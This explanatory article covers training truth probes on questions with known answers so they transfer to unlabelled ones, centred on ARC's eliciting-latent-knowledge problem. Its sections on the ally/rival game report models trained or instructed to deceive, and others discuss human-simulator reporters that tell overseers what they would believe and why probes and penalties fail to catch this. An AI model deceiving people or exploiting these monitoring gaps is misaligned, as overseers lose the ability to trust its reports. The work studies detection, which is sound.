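# Training probes on questions with known answers so that they work on questions without them

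## Probes, and the questions nobody can label

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a neural network to predict something about the network's input, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers can train a probe only on examples whose answers they know, but they mainly want to use it on questions whose answers they do not know, such as whether a program written by an AI system contains a concealed flaw, or whether the system's account of its own conduct is accurate. A probe that is accurate on questions people can check may still fail on these. Several researchers have proposed adding regularisation terms, which are extra penalties during training, to help the accuracy carry over. Experiments have so far found mostly small or unreliable gains over simple probes.

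### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. An eight-token sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." therefore gives 256 vectors, or about a million numbers.

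A simple probe uses only one of those vectors per example, so its designer has to pick a layer and a token. Poulis and colleagues use the final token, the full stop. Each position in such a model can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares the last token, all tokens, and an average across tokens, and uses the average instead. Designers usually choose the layer by trying several.

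According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced probes for two image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true. In all such work, training changes the probe and leaves the model fixed.

### From activations to a probability

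The best-studied kind is the linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define as logistic regression at a single layer and token. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that long predates neural language models. Write x for the activation vector. The probe has one weight for each number in x, collected in a vector w, and one further number b, the bias. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b:

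z = w·x + b

The score z can be any number, positive or negative. To turn it into a probability p that the statement is true, the probe applies the sigmoid function:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores near 0. Geometrically, w is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and z measures how far the activation lies along it. That is why much of the literature uses "truth direction" to mean the weights of a linear probe.

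Training means finding values of w and b that fit a set of labelled examples. Let y be the label, 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For any given example, one of the two terms is zero. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a case in which the score is 0.833 and the probability is 0.70. The loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36, if the label is 1, and −log 0.30, or 1.2, if the label is 0. Confident mistakes give a much larger loss, such as 4.6 when a false statement gets a probability of 0.99. The label loss of a probe is the average of L over the training examples.

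The gradient descent algorithm then lowers this average in small steps. For a single example, the slope of the loss with respect to weight j is (p − y) times activation j, so each step moves the weights in proportion to the error. Jurafsky and Martin note that the loss for logistic regression is convex, so gradient descent has no local minima to get stuck in.

### Where a regularisation term enters

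Activation vectors are long, and labelled examples are often few. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred statements, many different settings of w can sort every training example correctly. A regularisation term expresses a preference among them:

total loss = label loss + strength × penalty

The penalty is some quantity computed from the probe, and the strength is a number the experimenter chooses. The choice of strength can matter as much as the choice of penalty. In the most common version, L2 regularisation, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose probe A has a label loss of 0.10 and squared weights that sum to 50, while probe B has a label loss of 0.12 and a sum of 5. At a strength of 0.001, the totals are 0.150 for A and 0.125 for B, so training favours B even though it fits the labels slightly less well. At a strength of 0.0001, the totals are 0.105 for A and 0.1205 for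 B, so training favours A.

The penalty in the formula can depend on the probe's outputs for particular inputs as well as on the size of its weights. For example, it can penalize the probe for giving two rewordings of a statement different scores. This kind of penalty needs no labels, so an experimenter can compute it on questions that nobody can answer. Most proposals for improving probes on such questions rely on this.

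### Scoring a probe with AUROC

Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one.

Take five statements, three true and two false. The probe gives the true ones 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the false ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one:

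| True statement's score | Against 0.6 | Against 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | higher | higher |
| 0.7 | higher | higher |
| 0.4 | lower | higher |

The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 is lower, at three out of five, because the probe misjudges the true statement at 0.4 and the false one at 0.6.

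An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing achieves. A value near 0, which does occur in practice, means the probe separates the two classes almost perfectly but ranks them the wrong way round. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount on a new set of questions. This is convenient for research, but it can make a probe look more useful than it is. Acting on the probe's scores requires a cut-off, and without labels for the new questions there is no direct way to check where the cut-off should be.

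### Contrast pairs

Many experiments feed the model each question twice. A contrast pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the answer given. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, build theirs by appending each possible answer to the same prompt. For one sum the pair could be:

- 37 + 15 = 52. True
- 37 + 15 = 52. False

The probe takes as input the activations at the final word, which is the answer. Everything else (the topic, the length, the size of the numbers) is the same in both inputs, so any difference between the two activation vectors must come from the answer. If the questions are labeled, an experimenter can concatenate the two vectors and run logistic regression on the result.

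Exactly one member of a contrast pair is correct, even when no one knows which. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses this fact to fit a probe without labels. As Mallen and colleagues point out, a probe on contrast pairs takes different activations as input than a probe on the end of the bare prompt, so a difference in their scores may come from the inputs rather than the training method. A fair baseline for CCS is therefore a supervised probe that also uses the contrast pairs.

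### The SmartVault

The best-known statement of the problem with unlabelled questions comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's central component is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would record next. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate as good, with the diamond still on its pedestal.

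Some sequences, however, lead to footage that looks fine even though the diamond is gone. A thief may replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the lens. The predicted video then looks the same as it would if the diamond were safe. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that video correctly without somehow representing the tampering that causes it, so its activations would contain information that people can't see in the footage.

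Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras is sensible, but they don't rely on it, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could get around any given set of sensors. It also seems unstable to them for people to keep installing equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Their alternative is to attach a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A linear probe is about the simplest possible reporter. Training it requires scenes with known answers. People can get these by letting a weak AI run the vault, because its actions are simple enough for a person to follow and any interference with a camera is obvious. These scenes form the easy set. The hard set contains the scenes that matter, in which a stronger system carries out plans that no human evaluator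 understands, so evaluators who tried to label them would often be wrong. Transfer is how well a probe trained on one set of questions performs on another, and this approach depends on transfer from the easy set to the hard set.

Christiano and colleagues see some hope here. The predictor already has to model what is going on, and the most natural way for a reporter to answer may be to translate that into human terms. But they have no argument that training will produce such a reporter, a "direct translator", rather than a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give identical answers on the easy set.

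### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. "Latent" refers to information that a model uses internally but does not show in its output. ARC's short notice about the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

It can be unclear what a model "knows", so Christiano and colleagues consider only clear cases. They count an answer as a failure of elicitation only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model has the information that makes it wrong. The clearest evidence that the model has this information is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while the reporter denies that the event happened.

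Mallen and colleagues extend the problem to language models. They assume a model is knowledgeable but people have reason to distrust its output, and they look for patterns in its activations that track the truth even when its output doesn't. A model's output can be untrustworthy even if the model isn't scheming. A model trained to imitate human annotators will reproduce their errors, and one optimised to write convincing sales pitches has little pressure to be accurate. Asking either model again only produces another answer shaped by the same flawed training.

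Reading the output more closely does not always help. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a case in which two models both deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one denial is true. Because the words are the same, a reader can't tell from the text alone which model has the goal, and any evidence has to come from the models themselves. Mallen and colleagues observe that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's own answers, as long as it makes different errors from the model and the human annotators.

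### Failures that held-out data does not reveal

A classifier overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data, which makes it look better than it is. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a feature that happens to occur in only one class. Training gives that feature a very high weight, although the link is a coincidence. The usual safeguard is to test the classifier on labelled examples kept out of training, where the coincidence disappears and the score drops. Penalising large weights often reduces overfitting.

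That check works because the held-out examples are of the same kind as the training examples. For the same reason, it can't reveal when a probe relies on a pattern that both sets share. Suppose an experimenter labels 1,000 SmartVault scenes run by the weak AI, trains on 800 and tests on 200. A near-perfect score rules out much of the ordinary overfitting. But all the tampering in the 1,000 scenes is tampering that a person can spot. A probe that detects visible signs of tampering would pass the test but miss a theft that leaves no visible signs.

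Researchers have seen this failure in much simpler settings. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about which country a city is in. From the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of that form. On versions containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, classifying true statements as false and false ones as true. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which probes transferred among tasks that use similar skills, such as recalling facts, but failed on tasks of a different type.

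The second set of questions in these experiments had labels, so the probe's failure was visible. A real set of hard questions has no labels, and a failed probe would give scores just as confident as a working one. Experimenters therefore have to substitute questions whose answers they know, keeping the labels out of training and using them only to grade the probe.

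## Why correct labels do not settle what a probe has learned

The case for training a probe on the easy set and using it on the hard set rests on four premises:

1. The model encodes the answer to the hard question somewhere in its activations.
2. A probe as simple as logistic regression can read it.
3. Training on the easy set picks out the feature that encodes the answer, and not some other feature.
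4. The same feature carries the answer on the hard set.

Experiments give fair support to the claims that models encode answers and that simple probes can read them, although the activations often add little to what the output already shows. The claim about training is the weakest, because several features can fit a set of correct labels equally well.

### Hidden factual knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models encode answers that they don't give. They put about 1,700 questions to three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a record label. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and another language model marked them right or wrong. If the correct answer never came up, Gekhman and colleagues added it to that model's answers.

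They measure a model's knowledge of a question as the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. This is close to an AUROC computed within a single question. They score answers in four ways. Three use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, and the fourth uses a linear probe on the activations.

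One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. The probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in all eight right-wrong pairs, while the "True" score did so in five and the probability of generating each answer did so in three.

The probe beat the best output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. That share falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the true answer a probability below 0.01. Because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions the model answers correctly, the result is also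 a modest example of transfer to questions that are hard for the model.

Other comparisons find much smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds activations to a strong set of output-side signals for two models. AUROC rises by 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions, but by 0.0016 and 0.0040 on a task where the baseline was already near its ceiling. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correctness beats the best prompt-based baseline by 2.4 percentage points over all items, but loses to it by 2.5 points on obscure ones. The paper attributes this to correctness being a relation between an answer and the world, which a model does not need to represent.

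A probe may also seem to know which answers are correct partly because it detects which questions are difficult. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model given the same question. On full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so another model's activations are a good substitute. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths. Difficulty can't explain the *Inside-Out* result in the same way, since that probe ranks different answers to the same question.

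A simple probe seems to be enough to read whatever information is in a model's activations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that logistic regression and another linear method classify statements more accurately than small neural networks do, and Ashuach and colleagues got similar results from linear and neural-network probes. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimates less common statistics more accurately than the language model does in its written answers.

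### Direct translators and human simulators

Even if the answer is in the activations and a linear probe could read it, training still has to find the right probe. Christiano and colleagues explain the difficulty by imagining that both the predictor in the SmartVault and the people watching it reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space. A person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "in the robber's pack".

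The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and gives the matching human description. The human simulator uses only the video and the sequence of actions to compute what a person who saw them would conclude. If the diamond is gone but the video looks normal, the direct translator's answer is that it is gone, and the human simulator's is that it is safe.

The two reporters give identical answers on the easy set, so they have the same loss there under any loss function. Adding more scenes of the same kind does not change this.

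Labelling errors make this problem worse when they are systematic, meaning that they follow from what people believe. When a convincing fake fools the labeller, the human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe, matches the wrong label. The direct translator, which answers from the model's own information about the scene, does not match it, so training favours the simulator. A random slip on an obvious scene doesn't have this effect because it raises the training loss equally for both.

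Christiano and colleagues consider labelling errors the easier problem to solve. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, and having an AI critic point out reasons for doubt. If the direct translator can be learned from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be tolerable.

Christiano and colleagues also consider labels that an ordinary observer could not supply. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scenes using inside knowledge. These labels would penalise a reporter that imitates the fooled observers. But a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of, would still fit them. That reporter would fail only when the AI used a trick beyond human understanding. Giving the operator AI assistance would let the labels cover more tricks, but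 not all of them, so Christiano and colleagues turn to penalties that might favour the direct translator.

### A two-feature example

The tie is easy to reproduce with a linear probe. Suppose the activations contain just two numbers. The first, t, is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second, h, is +1 if people believe the statement and −1 if they don't. With weights (a, b) and no bias term, the probe's score is

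z = a·t + b·h

The easy set contains only statements that people judge correctly, so h always equals t and the score is (a + b)·t. Any weights with a + b above zero classify every example correctly. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−(a + b))) for every example, so it also depends only on the sum. All the probes below have a + b = 4 and a loss of 0.018.

On statements that people get wrong, h equals −t, so the score becomes (a − b)·t. This has the same sign as t only if a is greater than b.

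| Weights (a, b) | Score for a true statement people believe | Score for a true statement people disbelieve | AUROC where people are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The probe with weights (4, 0) is a direct translator, and the one with weights (0, 4) is a human simulator. Longer training doesn't favor either one. The two activations are always equal here, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them, a − b, stays at its initial value. A penalty on large weights does select a single solution, but which one depends on how strongly each feature appears in the activations, not on what the feature means.

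If people are wrong about 10 statements out of 1,000 and label them accordingly, the human simulator's average loss stays at 0.018. The direct translator has a loss of about 4.02 on each of those 10, which raises its average to 0.058. Even though 99% of the labels are correct, the human simulator, which does not track the truth, has less than a third of the direct translator's loss.

### Other things a truth probe may track

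Human belief is only one of the features that can coincide with truth on an easy set. A probe trained on correct labels may have learned any of the following:

| Possible target | Where it differs from the truth |
|---|---|
| What people believe | Common misconceptions |
| What the model will output | Questions the model answers wrongly, or lies about |
| What the model judges to be correct | Mistakes the model would stand by |
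| What the prompt prescribes | Prompts that call for a false answer |

The overlap with human belief may come from how models learn. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode linearly as consistency with the majority of their training examples. By that description, a model would encode a widespread misconception as true.

Some evidence suggests that probes don't simply follow what a model is saying. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures and tested falsehoods that the figures would have believed, such as the claim, accepted in Darwin's time, that light travels through an aether. The model stayed in character in 98.4% of identity checks, but the training raised the probe's scores for these falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale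 where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The falsehoods still ended up at 0.43, not far below the midpoint, and Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

A probe can learn to predict the model's output. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The second probe is more accurate, often above 90%. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe to a model's first answer in a conversation and leaves it unchanged as the user replies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moves with the answer the model keeps.

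The model's own judgement is harder to separate from truth, because the two usually agree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) had four models answer questions about maths and films, then asked each model whether its answer was right. The test used only correct answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A probe that tracks correctness should score the rejected correct answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

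Lu trained difference-in-means probes, whose direction runs from the average activation of wrong answers to that of correct ones. The training labels recorded only correctness. Each probe was trained on one subject and tested on the other, which gives eight comparisons across the four models. In all eight, the probes tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct ones. Their AUROC for correctness was between 0.126 and 0.433, where 0.5 is chance. Lu also tried to isolate a direction for correctness by averaging out the model's judgement, but its AUROC across subjects was still below chance, from 0.167 to 0.441. The test cases were deliberately selected so that correctness and the model's judgement conflicted, so the results don't show how often a probe would make this mistake in ordinary use.

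### Perfect aliasing

The answer a prompt tells the model to give can match the true answer on every training example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

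If the secret bit is 1, the prescribed answer is 1 for an ally and 0 for a rival. The labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are therefore identical on ally trials. Training a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" on only those trials is the same calculation and produces the same weights.

On rival trials, one label is always the opposite of the other. Reversing the labels turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one, so the probe's two scores on rival trials must satisfy

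AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

This identity follows from the labels alone, for any model and any layer. So a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994. Jayabahu checked the identity on 751 combinations of experiment and layer and found a largest deviation of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error and confirms that the code works.

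Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to reward some models for deceiving rivals, and instructed others to deceive them. For each model, Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials and another on both ally and rival trials, using the true bit as the label for both probes. The scores below show how large the effect can be. They are AUROCs for predicting the true bit at the final layer, on about 150 held-out rival trials per run.

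| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gave all rivals the same bit | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

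The last column shows that the deceptive models still represented the truth, since the bit can be read perfectly from the same activations. The ally-trained scores alone might suggest otherwise. Aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail, and in the Mistral result the ally-trained probe happened to follow the truth.

The comparison between the last two columns does not isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, including some labelled rival trials, while the others had 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers of examples. The bit also appears explicitly in the prompt, so a probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt.

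To address the second concern, Jayabahu made the bit depend on a comparison, such as which of two queues is longer. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading something the model had computed. A probe trained only on ally trials fell to 0.374 at layer 40. This reversal was weaker than in the main game, and the model also gave false answers less consistently, doing so on only 54.5% of rival trials.

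Validation on held-out ally trials can't detect the fault, because the truth and the prescribed answer coincide there too. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, trained a probe on ally trials under one version, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When new probes were each trained on ally trials under the version being tested, their AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one version, the old and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000 on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080.

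Telling such probes apart requires including examples where the possible targets disagree and the truth is known. Jayabahu acknowledges that this requires labelled cases of deception, which people monitoring a model may not have if they have not yet caught it deceiving anyone.

### Whether the same feature works on hard questions

Even a probe that tracks truth throughout the easy set could fail on hard questions if the model encodes their answers differently. Mallen and colleagues report encouraging evidence from models they trained to answer truthfully when a prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". Probes trained on easy questions in Alice's contexts still picked up much of the truth about hard questions in Bob's contexts, where the model's output was wrong. This suggests that the model represents the answer in a way that doesn't depend on who is named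 in the prompt.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that probes transfer less well between tasks that need different skills. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) offers one possible reason. When a model has the relevant knowledge, the signal of truthfulness depends mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When it lacks the knowledge, the signal comes from patterns in the generated answer. A probe trained on well-known facts could learn the first signal and then detect little in answers about obscure ones.

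Probes also failed in this way in Jayabahu's game. They were trained on both ally and rival trials with the bit stated in the prompt, and their labels separated the truth from the prescribed answer. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B when they were applied, without retraining, to the version where the model has to infer the bit. Probes trained on that version reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the answer was linearly readable, but the original probes ranked it the wrong way round.

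## Penalties proposed on theoretical grounds, and their counterexamples

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, a penalty added to the loss can determine which one training finds. Christiano and colleagues examined five penalties that might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, and found a counterexample to each. A 2022 contest produced many more proposals, with much the same result. This theoretical work shows that none of the penalties is guaranteed to work, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail in real models.

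### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, which is a specific way the predictor might work and people might answer questions. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the test case contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

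A test case only has to be possible, so the ones below assume that the predictor and the people watching the SmartVault both reason with Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to be much messier, but they want a strategy that works however a model turns out, including when it uses a Bayes net. The game ends when nobody can break a strategy, which would then be ready for experiments, or when a test case defeats every strategy anyone can think of.

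They give two reasons for working this way. They can check many strategies on paper in the time one experiment would take. They also worry that some failures may appear only in models far more capable than those of 2021, when there might be little time left to find a new approach.

Their pseudocode adds each penalty to the reporter's loss with a weight of 0.1. They assume the labels contain no errors, so the two reporters fit them equally well and training ends up with whichever has the smaller penalty.

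### Complexity

A penalty on complexity might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator seems to have less to store. It only has to define each human concept, such as "diamond", in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. The pseudocode measures complexity as the sum of the reporter's squared weights, although Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is the most realistic measure.

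A very detailed predictor is the counterexample to penalizing complexity. The human simulator's size depends only on how people think, but the direct translator grows as the predictor's model becomes more detailed. If the predictor models the world in terms of fundamental physics, the direct translator has to identify atoms from fields, then molecules, and eventually people, before it can count the people in a room. At some level of detail, the human simulator becomes simpler than the direct translator.

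An appendix gives an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so doubling the number of cells doubles what it stores. The human simulator stores only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the penalty favours the simulator.

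Training a separate reporter for each question helps somewhat, because the direct translator then has to translate only the few concepts in that question, while the human simulator still needs the whole human model. But even one concept can be arbitrarily complicated to translate. The penalty should work when the predictor's model is small compared with the human's, but Christiano and colleagues worry about other cases.

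### Computation time

A penalty on the time the reporter takes might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to run through the human model to answer even one question. The pseudocode times the reporter directly. In practice, a designer would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture, so that gradient descent could reduce it.

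A very large predictor causes trouble here too, because if it has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question. But size alone isn't enough for a counterexample, since the human simulator has to work out the most likely explanation for a video, which can also take a lot of computation. The predictor has already done its own version of that work and the translator can reuse it, so the translator's advantage may grow with the predictor's size.

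The breaker therefore has to assume that training never presents the human simulator with a very hard inference problem. Such problems exist, but one example, recovering a message from its encrypted form, could also be too hard for the direct translator, so it would not separate the two. Separating them would require a set of questions that are very hard to answer from the video but easy for a reporter that can read what happened. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might build such a set, and they found this penalty much more hopeful than the one on complexity.

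### Reading variables computed late in the predictor

The predictor computes the predicted video last, after the variables that describe the diamond, so a direct translator shouldn't need the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing the reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads. This also includes the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing everything else itself.

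The exact version relies on the predictor generating its internal state from random numbers. The reporter receives these numbers and the inputs instead of the state, so it must recompute any variable it needs. The penalty is the time this takes. A late variable incurs a larger penalty because the reporter must first compute everything that leads up to it.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake picture in front of the camera, and the picture later rips. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as it has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to continue until it has computed whether the rip shows on camera.

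The counterexample is a reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be in the room or that people will believe it is. For example, a robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still uncertain but people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, so the reporter stops there and answers that it is safe.

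This reporter is bad, but part of it is useful, because establishing facts about the diamond requires something like direct translation. Christiano and colleagues hope to extract that part with imitative generalisation, a proposed technique that searches for information people could use to do a task well, instead of training a model to do the task directly. They see a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough that bad reporters typically contain such a part.

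### Working with many different predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. It would produce gibberish if attached to a different predictor. A human simulator only needs the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. This suggests penalising the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

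Nobody can count those predictors directly, so the pseudocode estimates how easy it is to find a simpler one that fits:

penalty = L(θ) − L(θ′) + ‖r‖²

Here θ is the weights of the real predictor, and r is the weights of the reporter. L(θ) adds the squared weights of θ to a measure of how implausible people find the reporter's answers when it works with predictor θ. Minimizing L by gradient descent, starting from θ, gives the alternative predictor θ′. If the reporter depends on many details of the real predictor, gradient descent cannot lower L by much, so the difference between the first two terms is small. If the reporter works with almost any predictor, gradient descent finds a much simpler one, and the difference is large.

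A bad reporter can keep this penalty low by storing a description of one particular predictor. It makes a few spot checks against the description, gives nonsensical answers if the predictor doesn't match, and otherwise simulates a human. It works only with that predictor and needs little extra time. Its only significant extra requirement is storing the description, which may be short even for an enormous predictor. For example, a simulation of physics can apply a few laws to a vast number of atoms.

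Christiano and colleagues still see significant promise in this penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is usually true.

### Inconsistency across inputs

The penalties so far are applied to one scene at a time. A human simulator also treats each scene separately, which can make it detectable. If two scenes are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, its answers about tampering will differ for no good reason. Christiano and colleagues propose running the reporter on many inputs, tallying its answers, and having people rate how implausible the overall pattern is.

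In the worked example, a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, helps to corrupt the camera. When the system takes this action, the predictor's probability of tampering is 49%, and its probability that the vault successfully defends the diamond is 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the action's effect and would put both probabilities at 1%.

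The human simulator starts with the predictor's videos, half of which show a safe diamond, and explains each video as a person would. Since people consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, it attributes half of the safe-looking videos to each.

| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
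| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

In the human simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain the video. Penalising this negative correlation favours the direct translator.

The breaker replies with a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers and adjusts them until the suspicious correlations disappear. This requires information about the direction in which people are wrong about each kind of action. Running the full predictor many times to get this information would take a lot of computation, but a smaller model might be enough. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could catch many human errors with a tiny fraction of the computation.

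The adjusted answers might look more consistent than the direct translator's, because people's beliefs contain errors that an honest reporter would not repeat. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether this problem was fatal, and they described their argument against consistency checks as far from watertight. A reporter that can't predict which other inputs people will compare has to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possibilities, and answering honestly might be the way to do that with the least computation. It therefore makes sense to combine consistency checks with the penalty on computation time.

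### The 2022 prize proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited others to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) lists the assumptions that a proposal had to handle together. For instance, the direct translator could be arbitrarily complex and slow, while the human simulator was fast and the predictor had a short description. Tampering could also leave no trace that people would ever find. A proposal could win by working under these conditions or by showing that some of them were impossible.

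The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize, according to *ELK prize results* (2022). It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the listed counterexamples but did not have to solve the problem. Most proposals resembled approaches ARC had already considered.

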